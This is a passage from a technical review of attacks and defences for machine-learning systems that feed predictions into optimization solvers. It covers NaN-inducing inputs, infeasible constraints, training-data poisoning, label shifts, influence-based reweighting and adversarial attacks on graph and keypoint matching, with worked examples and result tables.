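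None of the three searches produced a NaN against the defence at B = 2, 10, 100 or 200. For repaired matrices, the evidence is stronger than a count of failed attacks, because the repair keeps the condition number of any non-zero matrix within B. The repair doesn't work on a matrix of all zeros, because its largest singular value is zero and there is no positive value to raise the others to. The search for such a matrix failed, which suggests that an attacker may have trouble producing one, at least on the Sudoku task.

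Another gap is that limiting the condition number of A doesn't guarantee that every matrix the solver builds from A is well conditioned. In a small test with a different activation function, tanh, an attack produced a NaN even though A had a low condition number, because one of these intermediate matrices was badly conditioned. With the defence at B = 2, the attack failed in that test too.

### What the defence does to ordinary performance

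Wong and colleagues also trained networks with the defence in place and tested them on unaltered inputs. Lower losses are better, and the numbers after ± show how much results varied between training runs:

| Training | Synthetic loss, 40 by 50 | Synthetic loss, 50 by 50 | Sudoku cells correct | Speed-planning loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 24.99 ± 2.03 | 4.43 ± 0.93 | 91% ± 20 | 7,929 ± 38,565 |
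| B = 2 | 9.14 ± 0.77 | 6.41 ± 0.58 | 94% ± 15 | 6.64 ± 3.52 |
| B = 10 | 11.67 ± 1.26 | 11.53 ± 0.71 | 96% ± 9 | 83.3 ± 404.8 |
| B = 100 | 23.36 ± 2.08 | 6.36 ± 1.50 | 93% ± 16 | 117.8 ± 443 |
| B = 200 | 23.27 ± 1.75 | 3.93 ± 0.07 | 93% ± 16 | 1,382 ± 6,906 |

Wong and colleagues conclude that, with a well-chosen B, the defence does not reduce accuracy and can improve it. They suggest that well-conditioned matrices give more stable gradients during training. The speed-planning results fit this explanation best. The spread of the undefended losses is about five times their average, so a few runs with very high losses probably account for most of that average, and B = 2 seems to have prevented such runs. In the ReLU version of the task, only 12.8% of undefended training runs succeeded, even without an attacker.

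The other results are weaker evidence. On the 50-by-50 synthetic task, three of the four settings did worse than no defence. The synthetic losses are also a poor measure of useful performance, because the bins are random and there is no pattern to learn. A model that gives all 50 bins equal probability has a loss of ln 50, or about 3.91, which is close to the best result in that column. On Sudoku, the differences in accuracy are smaller than the variation between runs.

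One simpler defence, adding a small multiple of the identity matrix, stopped the attacks on the 50-by-50 task, but it applies only to square matrices and can make some of them singular. Another, limiting the network's Lipschitz constant, is common for image classifiers but did not stop AllZeroRowCol, because the attack drives the smallest singular value to zero and the limit restrains only the largest.

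### Why fixed constraints close this opening

This attack does not work on a shortest-path or assignment layer with predicted costs and fixed constraints, because changing the input image cannot alter the constraint matrix.

A singular constraint matrix doesn't make a combinatorial solver fail. In an assignment problem, the row equations and the column equations each add up to the statement that the total number of pairs is n. One equation is therefore redundant, so the constraint matrix is always singular. The Hungarian algorithm still finds the best pairing because it never inverts that matrix. A quadratic-program layer with the same equations might fail on every input, but an engineer could fix it permanently by deleting one equation.

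The danger comes from layers whose constraints depend on the input. Paulus, Rolínek and colleagues (2021), in *CombOptNet*, built a layer that learns both the costs and the constraints of an integer program, which they write as

minimise c·y, subject to Ay ≤ b, with y restricted to whole numbers in a bounded range.

Infeasibility, where no allowed y satisfies all the constraints, matters more here than singularity. Paulus and colleagues note that the layer's output is then undefined. Training soon corrects this, because the updates push the constraints away from the known correct solution until that solution satisfies them. A deployed system can't make this correction because it has no known solution.

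Learning the constraints doesn't by itself give an attacker this opening. Paulus and colleagues learned one set of constraints for all images in their image-matching experiment, so someone who alters a picture after training can change only the costs. In another experiment, a network took ten sentences describing items as input and predicted the items' prices and weights and the capacity of a knapsack. These constraints change with the input, but an attacker can make the problem infeasible only by making the predicted capacity negative, because otherwise the solver can choose no items. A more promising attack would lower the predicted weights, so that the solver picks more than the real knapsack can hold.

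### Constraints that contradict each other

Wong and colleagues also looked for inputs that make inequalities contradict each other. They used Farkas' lemma, a standard result in linear programming. It says that Ax ≤ b has no solution exactly when some vector y, with no negative entries, satisfies

Aᵀy = 0 and b·y < 0.

For example, x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 3 can't both hold. The second can be written as −x ≤ −3. Taking y = (1, 1) then adds the two inequalities, which gives 0 ≤ −2. The attack turns the conditions on y into a loss and changes the input to reduce that loss. It worked on a synthetic problem with a 2-by-2 matrix. On larger matrices it was much slower, and the solver sometimes failed before the attack had done anything, so Wong and colleagues left those cases for later work.

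An attacker may not need to make a problem completely infeasible. *Elastic ODYN* (2026), which presents a solver for robotics, explains that interior-point methods can fail or become unstable when a problem is only nearly infeasible. These methods approach the best solution through the interior of the allowed region, so they need that interior to exist. Many designs assume that a solution exists. *Differentiation Through Black-Box Quadratic Programming Solvers* (2024), for instance, assumes that the program is feasible and strictly convex.

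One remedy is to let the solver break constraints but penalize it for doing so. *A Hybrid Learning-to-Optimize Framework for Mixed-Integer Quadratic Programming* (2025) adds slack variables, which measure how far each constraint is broken. Under mild conditions, the solution to an infeasible problem then has the smallest possible violation. If the penalty is the sum of the squared violations, the answer to x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 3 is x = 2, which breaks both limits by 1. As with the repaired matrix, the solver always returns an answer, but that answer may be unsafe to use.

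### Decisions that break the real constraints

Predicted constraints can also be consistent but wrong. The solver then returns a normal-looking decision that nobody can carry out, as with the power schedules based on altered forecasts.

Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Decision-Focused Learning for Predicting Parameters in the Constraints*, address the same failure when ordinary prediction errors cause it. Their method, Odece, combines two losses. Let gᵢ be the amount by which a decision exceeds limit i under the predicted constraints, x̂ the solver's decision, x* the truly best one and m a safety margin. In simplified form, the losses are

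infeasibility loss = Σ max(0, m − gᵢ(x̂)), over the real constraints that x̂ breaks

optimality loss = Σ max(0, m + gᵢ(x*)), over all constraints

In practice, Mandi and colleagues add smooth versions of the two losses, weighting the infeasibility loss by α and the optimality loss by 1 − α.

Suppose a knapsack's true capacity is 10 kilograms, the best selection weighs exactly 10 and m is 1. If the model predicts a capacity of 12 and the solver packs 12 kilograms, the infeasibility loss is 1 and the optimality loss is 0. If the model predicts 7, whatever the solver packs will fit, so the infeasibility loss is 0. But the best selection exceeds the predicted limit by 3, so the optimality loss is 4. A high α makes the model predict tighter limits, which lead to safer decisions with worse objective values.

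Mandi and colleagues tested Odece on knapsacks with 50 items and three capacity limits, and on a factory that buys ore of uncertain metal content to make brass. This table compares it, at α = 0.8, with two-stage training on squared error. The regret figures are relative and cover only the feasible decisions:

| Task | Infeasible, two-stage | Infeasible, Odece | Regret, two-stage | Regret, Odece |
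|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, predicted weights | 33.5% | 6.5% | 6.3% | 12.7% |
| Knapsack, predicted capacities | 58.8% | 3.8% | 17.1% | 42.8% |
| Brass production | 53.2% | 17.4% | 16.9% | 48.6% |

The trade-off is sometimes milder. With α = 0.5, Odece reduced infeasible decisions on the first task to 13.4%, with a regret of 8.1%. CombOptNet did much worse on these tasks, and between 65% and nearly 100% of its decisions were infeasible. But it was designed to learn whole sets of constraints, rather than a few unknown numbers in constraints that are otherwise known.

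These experiments had no attacker, but they show that ordinary prediction errors can make a third to more than half of a two-stage model's decisions infeasible. An attacker may therefore not have to change the predictions much to make the rest infeasible. Tighter predicted limits should also help against altered inputs, because the attacker has to loosen them further before a decision violates a real limit. Measuring how much they help would require a test that searches for the most harmful inputs.

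An operator may also have trouble spotting a bad constraint by eye. *A Solver-Free Framework for Scalable Learning in Neural ILP Architectures* (2022) learns constraints by treating them as classifiers that separate good solutions from bad ones. The paper acknowledges that people may not be able to interpret the learned constraints even when the true ones are simple.

### Bugs that hide a failure

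The appendix to *Beyond NaN* lists software faults that return ordinary-looking numbers, which are harder to detect than a NaN. Wong and colleagues found that lu_solve, a routine for solving linear equations, gave wildly wrong answers for singular matrices in PyTorch 1.8.1, and they reproduced the problem in TensorFlow 2.5.0. Both versions date from 2021, and PyTorch users had already reported the fault in 2020. Wong and colleagues say the software should raise an error that the calling program can handle.

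They found a similar fault in qpth, the quadratic-program solver used in all their main experiments. When the inequalities contradicted each other, qpth returned a wrong answer without a warning, while another solver, CVXPY, correctly reported that the same problem was infeasible. During training, updates to Q can also make the quadratic program non-convex and the loss erratic. Later software avoids this by representing Q in a form that keeps the program convex.

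In the ReLU version of speed planning, the layer's output violated the program's constraints 38.6% of the time on average, even though one constraint explicitly required the speed not to be negative. Wong and colleagues recommend that solvers check feasibility when in use and raise an error if there is no solution. The calling program can also check the returned x with little computation by substituting it into the equations and inequalities. This would catch a negative speed. It would also catch the answer (1, 100) in the example above if the program uses the original matrix rather than the repaired one.

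## Corrupted training data

An attacker who poisons the training data needs access only once, before training, and can affect decisions for as long as the trained model stays in use, whereas an attacker who alters inputs needs access every time the system makes a decision. Poisoning is harder to plan because the attacker has to predict how the altered records will change the network's weights, how the new weights will change the costs predicted for some later input, and whether the solver will then return a different solution.

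Kinsey (2024), in *Limitations of Data-Based Decision Making*, writes this as a nested problem. The work is a dissertation, and its chapter on poisoning adapts a paper that Kinsey and three co-authors presented at the GameSec conference in 2022. To their knowledge, nobody had studied such attacks before. In this report's notation, the attacker's problem is to

choose changes a₁, …, aₙ to maximise the harm c·x*(m(z; w)),

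where w minimises the training loss on the altered records (zᵢ + aᵢ, cᵢ),

and every entry of every aᵢ stays within a set limit.

Here z is the later input that the attacker targets, c is that input's true costs, and w is the predictor's weights. The limits are the attack's budget. Kinsey's attacker can change the features of every training record but not the recorded costs, although the same formulation can also include changes to the costs.

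Suppose road A always costs 5, and the cost of road B depends on a feature z. The model predicts wz for B and fits w by least squares to two records: a cost of 2 at z = 1 and a cost of 4 at z = 2. This gives w = 2. At a later input of z = 2.4, the model correctly predicts 4.8, and the solver picks B. Suppose an attacker then lowers both recorded features by 0.1 and the model is refitted. The fitted w rises to about 2.13 and the prediction to about 5.10, so the solver picks A, with a regret of 0.2.

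### Following the gradient through training and solver

To find such changes in a larger problem, Kinsey multiplies four rates of change:

- how the harm changes with the decision
- how the decision changes with the predicted costs
- how the predicted costs change with the weights
- how the weights change with the training data

The harm's rate of change is simple to compute, and ordinary backpropagation gives the rate for the predicted costs. A combinatorial solver's decision has a zero rate of change with respect to those costs almost everywhere. But Kinsey's decision problems include a quadratic term that makes the decision vary smoothly, so differentiating the optimality conditions gives its rate of change. If the two-road problem includes the quadratic term from the first section, with γ = 1, the solver sends 60% of the traffic along B, and this share falls by half a percentage point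 for every 0.01 added to B's predicted cost.

No formula gives the trained weights of a neural network, so Kinsey treats training as a series of gradient steps and differentiates each one. If η is the step size and g the gradient of the training loss, the two calculations run side by side:

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ − ηg

dwₜ/da = dwₜ₋₁/da − η·dg/da

In the example, the fully trained w changes at a rate of −0.4 per unit of the first recorded feature and −0.8 per unit of the second. Multiplying the four rates for the first feature gives (−0.2)(−0.5)(2.4)(−0.4) = −0.096, so the attacker should lower that feature. Kinsey's algorithm then takes a small step in the harmful direction, clips each change to its limit, retrains the model from scratch and repeats.

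Following every training step takes a lot of computation, but following only a few can give the wrong answer. Suppose training in the example starts at w = 0 and takes steps of 0.1 along the gradient of half the summed squared error. After two steps, the rate for the first feature is +0.1 instead of −0.4, so the attacker would move that feature the wrong way. Two steps from the trained value, w = 2, give −0.3, which at least has the right sign. MetaPoison, an earlier image-classifier attack that Kinsey adapted, follows only two steps but averages over several models at different stages of training.

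Decision-focused learning makes the attacker's calculation much harder. Its training gradient already contains the solver's derivative for every record, and the attacker has to differentiate that again at every step, which involves second derivatives and matrix inverses. Kinsey found that small numerical errors built up and that gradients often exploded or vanished.

Kinsey didn't test layers that return whole routes or pairings, which present another obstacle to an attacker. The SPO+ training gradient is a difference between two solver answers, so a small change to a recorded cost usually leaves it exactly the same. Differentiating the gradient with respect to that cost then gives zero, and the attacker needs another surrogate or a search that doesn't use gradients.

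### Direct attacks and attacks borrowed from a simpler model

Kinsey compared three learners. One used two-stage learning and another used decision-focused learning. The third, which Kinsey calls the simple joint model, is a network that outputs the decision directly, without a solver. Kinsey attacked this model with the adapted MetaPoison and the other two with the full gradient calculation, then tried some of these attacks on learners they weren't designed for.

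The learners faced three decision problems:

- Synthetic quadratic programs, with 250 or 750 training records and randomly generated constraints.
- Investment in 50 stocks, using 500 time steps of historical prices. The attacker altered the raw prices, which changed the features, the returns and the estimated risks together.
- Matching scientific papers, with 50 on each side. A network predicted citation links from the keywords in each paper.

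Only the matching problem is combinatorial, and Kinsey solved a relaxed version of it with a quadratic term, which returns fractional matches. The results therefore measure lost utility and don't show how often a one-to-one pairing would change.

The attack on the simple joint model barely harmed that model, and its effect on the other two was inconsistent or absent. Attacking the two-stage model directly worked much better on the synthetic problems. The altered data also harmed the decision-focused model, even though the attacker never computed a gradient for it. The attack also transferred on the matching problem and often, though inconsistently, on the stock problem. An attacker may therefore be able to avoid the most compute-intensive calculation by attacking a two-stage copy of the system.

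Direct attacks on the decision-focused model sometimes succeeded but were unreliable on the synthetic problems. On the stocks and the matching problem, they did more damage than direct attacks on the two-stage model. Kinsey thinks this is mostly because the decision-focused model had higher utility to begin with. Without an attack, its utility on the matching problem ranged from 2.65 to 4.59, compared with 2.37 to 2.90 for the two-stage model. All results are averages over five random seeds, and such wide ranges make small differences hard to trust.

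Larger budgets often produced weaker attacks. An attacker with a larger budget could always make the same changes as one with a smaller budget, so the search must have stopped at poor solutions, and the experiments probably understate how vulnerable the models are. Adding constraints to the synthetic problems changed the attack's success in no clear pattern, which makes the result for a new problem hard to predict. Kinsey concludes that this direct approach is probably not feasible against real-world models and suggests trying methods that need less computation, such as attacks on groups of partly trained models.

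### When the true costs shift after training

*Modeling Robustness in Decision-Focused Learning as a Stackelberg Game* (Johnson-Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies an adversary who leaves the training records intact but changes the labels, the true values that the model tries to predict. The adversary sees the decision that follows from the model's prediction, then shifts the true labels by a Euclidean distance of at most r to make that decision as bad as possible. The adversary can represent worst-case natural events, such as a new virus variant that changes how many hospital beds patients need. *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Predict-Then-Optimize Frameworks*, by Johnson-Yu, Finocchiaro and colleagues, gives the full account.

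The learner first commits to a model, and the adversary then responds. In two-stage learning, the learner optimizes prediction accuracy while the adversary tries to worsen decisions. One side's gain need not equal the other's loss, so the game is general-sum. In decision-focused learning, the learner tries to maximize the same decision quality that the adversary tries to minimize, so the game is zero-sum.

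Suppose r is 1 and a traveller can take either a route with two edges that cost 2 each or a direct road that costs 4.3. The two-edge route costs less before the shift. But the adversary can raise that route's total to 5.41 by adding about 0.71 to each edge, or raise the direct road's total to 5.3 by adding 1. A decision-focused learner that anticipates the shift therefore picks the direct road.

A two-stage learner that accounts for the same shift minimizes the distance between its predictions and the shifted costs. Predictions that lead the solver to the two-edge route can come within 0.64 of those costs, while predictions that lead it to the direct road can come no closer than 0.75. The more accurate predictions therefore lead to the route with the higher cost.

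Johnson-Yu and colleagues bound the damage. Define a prediction's worst-case loss as the quality of the best decision without a shift, minus the quality of the predicted decision under the worst shift. Then

0 ≤ loss of robust decision-focused learning ≤ loss of robust two-stage learning ≤ 2K‖ŷ − y‖ + Kr

where ŷ is the two-stage prediction, y the true label before the shift, and K a Lipschitz constant that limits how fast decision quality can change. The result assumes that such a constant exists and that both learners find the best solution to their own training problem. It also assumes a model so flexible that it can choose the prediction for each record separately, with no error on new data. Under these assumptions, the order of the two losses follows almost from the definitions, since robust decision-focused learning picks the prediction with the smallest worst-case loss.

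The zero-sum game also has a stable equilibrium under extra conditions, but these usually fail for combinatorial solvers because their decisions change abruptly. In the traveller's example, the best worst-case cost is 5.3 if the learner moves first and about 5.0 if the adversary does. The bound above doesn't depend on an equilibrium.

Johnson-Yu and colleagues prove, under their conditions on decision quality, that anticipating a shift can help only if the adversary's best responses to the ideal decision don't include every shift of size r. The problem has to be asymmetric in this sense, as when a missing hospital bed does more harm than a spare one, but asymmetry isn't enough. In an assignment problem with n pairs, the adversary's best response to any assignment is a single shift, which adds r√n to that assignment's cost. Because the increase is the same for every assignment, the best assignment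 before the shift is still the best choice.

In robust training, the program makes a prediction, solves the decision problem, searches for the worst shift in the label and updates the model against the shifted label. Johnson-Yu and colleagues tested this on four tasks, with 30 random seeds each. Two tasks were asymmetric (ordering hospital beds and choosing the k most useful resources) and two were symmetric (dividing money among stocks and choosing websites for advertisements).

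In both asymmetric tasks, even ordinary decision-focused learning did better than robust two-stage learning. Robust training made the decision-focused results less variable on the resource-choice task and improved the hospital decisions at the three largest budgets. All four methods performed about equally on the advertising task, as the theory predicts for a symmetric problem. On the stock task, the robust methods did better than the ordinary ones, which the theory doesn't predict. Johnson-Yu and colleagues point out that real models aren't as flexible as the theory assumes. The robust models were trained with the same shift budget later used to test them, which a defender usually can't know.

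### Tracing a bad decision to a training record

A defender who suspects poisoned data needs to know which records affect decisions. *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data* (Zhang, Amin and Perakis, 2026) estimates this using a small set of trusted records. Its method starts from influence functions, which estimate how a model's weights would change if one training record counted slightly more.

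Edges join each corner of a linear program's allowed region to other corners. The reduced cost of an edge is the change in total cost per unit of movement along it, which is c·d for cost vector c and edge direction d. A corner is optimal when none of its reduced costs is negative, and the smallest value of c·d/‖d‖ is the distance to the nearest border in cost space. For the routes with costs (2, 2) and (1.5, 1.5, 1.6), the reduced cost is 0.6 and this distance is 0.6/√5, or about 0.27. This distance is larger than the decision radius of 0.12 because it combines the changes to all five costs.

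The reduced-cost influence of a training record is the rate at which a reduced cost at a trusted input changes as the record gains weight. A useful record moves the prediction away from the nearest border when the model's decision is right, and towards it when the decision is wrong. Zhang and colleagues average these effects over the trusted inputs to score each training record, then retrain with more weight on high-scoring records.

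In the example with roads A and B, suppose someone adds a false record with a cost of 5 at z = 2. The fitted w rises to 2.22, the prediction at z = 2.4 becomes 5.33, and the solver wrongly picks A. If the defender has a trusted record at z = 2.4, the two genuine records get scores of +0.18 and +0.71, while the false one gets −0.89. Weighting each record by the exponential of its score lowers the prediction to 4.98, and the solver picks B again.

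Zhang and colleagues ran their main tests with random noise. On a 4-by-4 grid with 400 training records, they added noise to the costs in 20% of the records and kept 100 trusted ones. Reweighting removed 39% of the extra regret caused by the noise. A similar method based on SPO+ instead of reduced costs removed about 31%. On random linear programs, reweighting removed only about 15%. With a small neural network as the predictor, the version that worked best on the other tasks did worse than no reweighting, though a simpler version still helped.

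They also tested two kinds of deliberate corruption, in which a formula moves each recorded cost vector towards its nearest border. One uses a fixed distance. The other moves it just far enough to cross the border, or as far as a budget allows. This table gives the average regret on shortest paths, where "trimmed" means discarding the records with the largest prediction errors:

| Corruption | Clean data | No defence | Reweighted | Trimmed |
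|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, 20% of records | 0.826 | 0.960 | 0.909 | 0.854 |
| Fixed shift, 40% of records | 0.826 | 0.859 | 0.851 | 0.898 |
| Smallest shift, 30% of records | 1.242 | 1.241 | 1.241 | – |

The last row comes from a larger grid, so its regrets aren't comparable with those in the other rows. The method brought no improvement there, but the model trained on corrupted data had done as well as the one trained on clean data, so there was no damage to repair. Zhang and colleagues give a different explanation, that such small changes have too little influence for their method to detect.

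Trimming worked best against random noise, partly because it was given the true share of corrupted records. Against the fixed shift, it did worse than no defence because the corrupted records didn't have unusually large errors and it discarded many clean ones. Reweighting removed only about a quarter of the extra regret.

Even the fixed shift raised regret by only 4%, although it reversed the best decision for every record it touched. The model learns from all the records together, so changes chosen separately for each record can partly cancel out. An attacker who solved the nested problem would choose changes that work together. Zhang and colleagues didn't test such an attack, or an attacker who knows about the scores and tries to keep them high. The defence also depends on the trusted records being clean. They count as much in the final training as the most heavily weighted ordinary record,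 so corrupting them could do more harm than corrupting the rest.

### Where theory and experiments agree

Zhang and colleagues' theory suggests that reweighting works best with a moderate number of trusted records. The scores are unreliable if there are too few, and the defender can train on the trusted records alone if there are enough. The proof compares upper bounds on regret, not regret itself, but the experiments followed the same pattern. With noise in 20% of the records, reweighting based on 5 trusted records raised the average regret from 0.986 to 1.060, while reweighting based on 100 lowered it from 0.952 to 0.909. With noise in 30% of the records, training on the trusted records alone did best once there were 150.

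The experiments also support the geometric argument that prediction error is a poor measure of harm to decisions. In all four of Johnson-Yu and colleagues' tasks, the decision-focused models made larger prediction errors than the two-stage models, yet made clearly better decisions in the two asymmetric ones.

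## Attacks on keypoint and network matching

Kinsey measured the harm to matchings as lost utility, but research on graph matching directly counts incorrectly matched pairs. Graph matching means finding which nodes in two graphs correspond. The nodes may be keypoints in two photographs, such as the ears and paws of a dog, or user accounts in two social networks. Edges join neighbouring keypoints or users who are friends.

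In deep graph matching, a neural network computes a list of numbers, called features, for each node and scores every possible pair of nodes across the two graphs by how similar their features are. A matching solver or a Sinkhorn layer then turns the scores into a one-to-one pairing. If the objective includes only these scores, this is the assignment problem with the total maximized instead of minimized.

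Many matchers also compare edges, which makes the problem quadratic. Let xᵢₖ be 1 if node i of the first graph goes with node k of the second. The program must

maximise Σ sᵢₖxᵢₖ + Σ q(ik, jl)·xᵢₖxⱼₗ, under the same constraints as plain assignment.

Here sᵢₖ is the score for pairing i with k, and q(ik, jl) measures how similar edge i–j is to edge k–l. This edge score counts only if the solution pairs both i with k and j with l.

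Suppose a dog's two ears look identical, but in both photographs one ear is 30 pixels from the collar tag and the other is 50. The node scores for the ears tie, so plain assignment scores both pairings equally. If each matched pair of edges with the same length adds 1 to the score, the correct pairing scores 2 more than the swapped one. But including edges turns the problem into quadratic assignment, which, unlike plain assignment, is NP-hard, as *GMTR* (2023) notes, so most matchers approximate it. *Deep Graph Matching under Quadratic Constraint*, for example, passes the node scores through a Sinkhorn layer and then refines the result using the edges.

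### How one score can displace several pairs

The one-to-one constraint lets an attacker change pairs whose own scores stay the same. Take these scores, where higher is better and the correct pairs are A1, B2 and C3:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The correct pairing has a total score of 2.4. The next-best pairing is A2, B3, C1, with 2.1. If an attacker lowers the score for A1 from 0.8 to 0.4, the correct pairing's total falls to 2.0 and an exact solver returns the other pairing. All three pairs are now wrong, although B and C still score highest with their correct partners.

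Other pairing methods give different results after the same change. Matching each row to its highest-scoring column gets only A wrong, but it assigns both A and B to 2. Greedy pairing takes the highest remaining score, removes that row and column, and repeats. It picks B2 and C3, which leaves A with 1, so every pair is still correct.

A different change defeats only greedy pairing. If the attacker raises A2 from 0.7 to 0.9, the rival pairing's total is only 2.3, so the exact solver keeps the correct pairing. Greedy pairing takes A2, then C3, and has to match B with 1, which makes two pairs wrong. The constraint can therefore correct an error in one row or spread it to others.

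A Sinkhorn layer spreads errors in much the same way. If it multiplies the original scores by 10 before taking exponentials, each item's share for its correct partner is 0.73. After the attacker lowers A1 to 0.4, these three shares fall to between 0.40 and 0.42, and the shares for the rival's pairs rise to about 0.58.

Long chains of pairs are displaced only when the scores are close. If the same pattern had n items, the gap between the two pairings would be 0.1n, so an attacker who could change only one score would need a larger change as the chain grew. But altering a photograph usually changes many scores at once. In the 3-by-3 example, the decision radius is 0.3/6 = 0.05, so changing every score by slightly more than 0.05 in the worst directions is enough to move all three pairs.

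### Hiding a node among similar ones

In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Graph Matching* (NeurIPS 2020), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues presented what was, to their knowledge, the first attack on network matching. The attacker adds and deletes edges so that a node resembles many others in its own graph, which makes its partner in the other graph hard to find. The resemblance should also make the altered node harder for people to notice.

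The attack represents each node by its row in the adjacency matrix, which contains a 1 for every neighbour and a 0 for every other node. It then estimates how crowded the space around a row v is:

density(v) = (1/N) Σᵢ Πⱼ (1/bⱼ)·K((vⱼ − vᵢⱼ)/bⱼ)

Here N is the number of nodes, vᵢ is the row of node i, and K is a Gaussian curve. The bandwidth bⱼ controls how quickly a node's contribution falls as its row differs more from v in entry j.

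When every bandwidth is 1, a node whose row differs from v's in k entries contributes exp(−k/2) times as much as a node with an identical row. Suppose v is a user who is friends with users 1, 2 and 3, and three other users are friends with only 1 and 2. Each of those three differs from v in one entry, so each contributes 0.61 of the maximum. If the attacker deletes v's friendship with user 3, all four rows become identical and each contribution rises to 1.

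Real graphs have thousands of entries per row, and density estimates often fail with so many dimensions. The attack therefore starts with the same large bandwidth in every dimension and shrinks it only where doing so noticeably changes the density.

For each correct pair of nodes, the attacker maximises the squared distance between the two nodes after the matcher has mapped one into the other's graph, plus the density around each node. The attacker uses projected gradient descent to choose which edges to flip. Two small networks generate starting points for this search, so that it doesn't always begin with the original graph. Because edge flips are discrete, the attack trains these networks by adding Gaussian noise to their weights and measuring which changes do more harm.

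The budget limits how many edges the attacker can change at each node. Zhang and colleagues tried limits from 1 to 5 and recommend 2 or 3 to keep the attack hard to notice. But nodes in their sparsest graph have only 2.9 edges on average, so changing 2 or 3 could replace most of a node's neighbours. Their main experiments measure lost accuracy rather than whether anyone notices the changes.

They tested the attack on three pairs of graphs. The internet-routing graphs have about 11,000 nodes each, with 6,462 known matches. The Last.fm and LiveJournal social networks have 5,682 and 17,828 nodes, with 2,138 known matches. The third pair contains scientific co-authors in 2013 and 2014, with 28,478 and 26,455 nodes and 4,000 known matches. The matchers trained on 10% of the known matches, and each attack changed 5% of the edges. These are the percentages of the remaining matches that each matcher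 got wrong:

| Graphs | Matcher | Unaltered | Random changes | Best other attack | Dense-region attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet routing | SNNA | 53.9 | 57.5 | 63.1 | 64.2 |
| Internet routing | CrossMNA | 46.6 | 49.9 | 59.1 | 62.9 |
| Internet routing | DGMC | 34.7 | 37.6 | 49.6 | 54.9 |
| Social networks | SNNA | 45.2 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 61.2 |
| Social networks | CrossMNA | 50.4 | 52.0 | 64.8 | 69.6 |
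| Social networks | DGMC | 41.6 | 46.8 | 51.3 | 55.7 |
| Co-authors | SNNA | 56.1 | 59.8 | 68.7 | 74.2 |
| Co-authors | CrossMNA | 51.9 | 54.0 | 66.6 | 74.3 |
| Co-authors | DGMC | 63.2 | 68.8 | 75.4 | 80.7 |

The attack raised the error rate by 10 to 22 percentage points, compared with 2 to 6 points for random changes. It beat the best other attack by 1 to 8 points. Zhang and colleagues had adapted the other attacks from tasks such as node classification by giving them the matching loss. The matchers were already unreliable, getting 35% to 63% of the pairs wrong without an attack.

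Raising the density did damage as well as disguising the attack. A version that only maximised density did more damage than one that used the learned starting points without the density terms. This supports the idea that nodes with many close lookalikes are hard to match.

The altered edges also poison the training, because these matchers learn from the same two graphs they later match. Training on more known matches made the matchers more resistant, but the attack still clearly reduced their performance when they trained on 20% or more of the matches.

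*Integrated Defense for Resilient Graph Matching* argues that defences for single-graph tasks don't carry over directly to matching, which depends on relations within and between graphs. Lu and colleagues mention a defence that reverses the dense-region idea by spreading nodes farther apart. Zhang's later dissertation, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning Models on Multi-Graph Scenarios* (2023), reports that training on attacked graphs makes matchers more robust but provides no guarantee. It then turns to networks with a limited Lipschitz constant, which allow certified matching.

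More recent tests of network matching have used random noise. The benchmark *PLANETALIGN* (2025) randomly changes edges, node attributes and known matches. Two methods based on optimal transport, the family of problems that includes Sinkhorn normalisation, did best across the noise levels. This doesn't show how they would perform against an attacker who chooses which edges to change, since random changes also did little damage to Zhang and colleagues' matchers.

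### Moving pixels and keypoints

An attack on visual matching can change keypoint positions as well as the pixels around them. Moving a keypoint changes the features the network extracts there and the length and direction of every edge that meets the point. It may also change which keypoints the program connects.

*Appearance and Structure Aware Robust Deep Visual Graph Matching* (Ren, Bao and colleagues, 2022) studies changes to both pixels and keypoint positions. The images are 256 by 256 pixels and come from the Pascal VOC collection, which has 20 classes such as dogs, sofas and trains. The pixel attack can change each brightness value by up to 8 levels out of 256. The position attack can move each keypoint by up to 8 pixels horizontally and vertically, and the combined attack does both.

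The main target was NGMv2, a matcher that uses a graph neural network to approximately solve the quadratic problem. In one pair of sheep pictures, it matched all 9 keypoints correctly before any attack, 1 after the pixel attack and none after the combined attack.

The defence combines training on attacked examples with a regulariser, an extra term in the training loss. The regulariser pushes apart keypoints in the two images that look alike and are likely to be confused. If training lowered the three 0.7 scores to 0.5 in the 3-by-3 example, the closest rival's total would fall from 2.1 to 1.5, and the decision radius would triple to 0.15.

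For comparison, Ren and colleagues also trained NGMv2 on pixel attacks alone. The supplement to their paper gives these percentages of correct matches under attack:

| Attack | Ordinary training | Pixel-attack training | Full defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, targeted attack of Carlini and Wagner | 2.3 | 70.7 | 70.8 |
| Pixels, 50 gradient steps | 23.9 | 70.5 | 70.6 |
| Pixels and positions, 50 gradient steps | 21.5 | 54.1 | 69.6 |
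| Black-box attack computed on ordinary NGMv2 | – | 71.3 | 73.2 |

Pixel-attack training does almost as well as the full defence when the attacker changes only pixels. The full defence does much better under the combined attack, which moves keypoints in a way that pixel-attack training doesn't cover. Going from 20 to 50 gradient steps didn't lower the defended matcher's accuracy on pixel attacks, and the black-box attack did less harm than the white-box ones. Both results suggest that the defence does more than hide a useful gradient.

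In the first row, the Carlini and Wagner attack reduced the undefended matcher's accuracy to 2.3%, far below the 23.9% left after 50 gradient steps. Testing with gradient steps can therefore make an undefended matcher look more robust than it is. The combined attack also used gradient steps, so a stronger method might lower the defended accuracy further.

One version of the defence also raised accuracy on unaltered images slightly, from 80.4% with ordinary training to 81.1%. Training with random changes to positions and edges left it at 80.4%. Under a single-step combined attack, the defended version fell to 67.4%. This is lower than the 69.6% in the table after 50 steps, so the table's figure probably comes from a different version.

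Results for PCA-GM, an older matcher, show the trade-offs more clearly because they include unaltered images for every kind of training:

| Training of PCA-GM | Unaltered | Pixel attack | Position attack | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.8 | 14.0 | 31.5 | 12.6 |
| On pixel attacks | 54.5 | 54.2 | 36.7 | 36.5 |
| On position attacks | 66.2 | 46.2 | 51.1 | 38.1 |
| With the regulariser | 60.9 | 56.8 | 46.1 | 44.2 |

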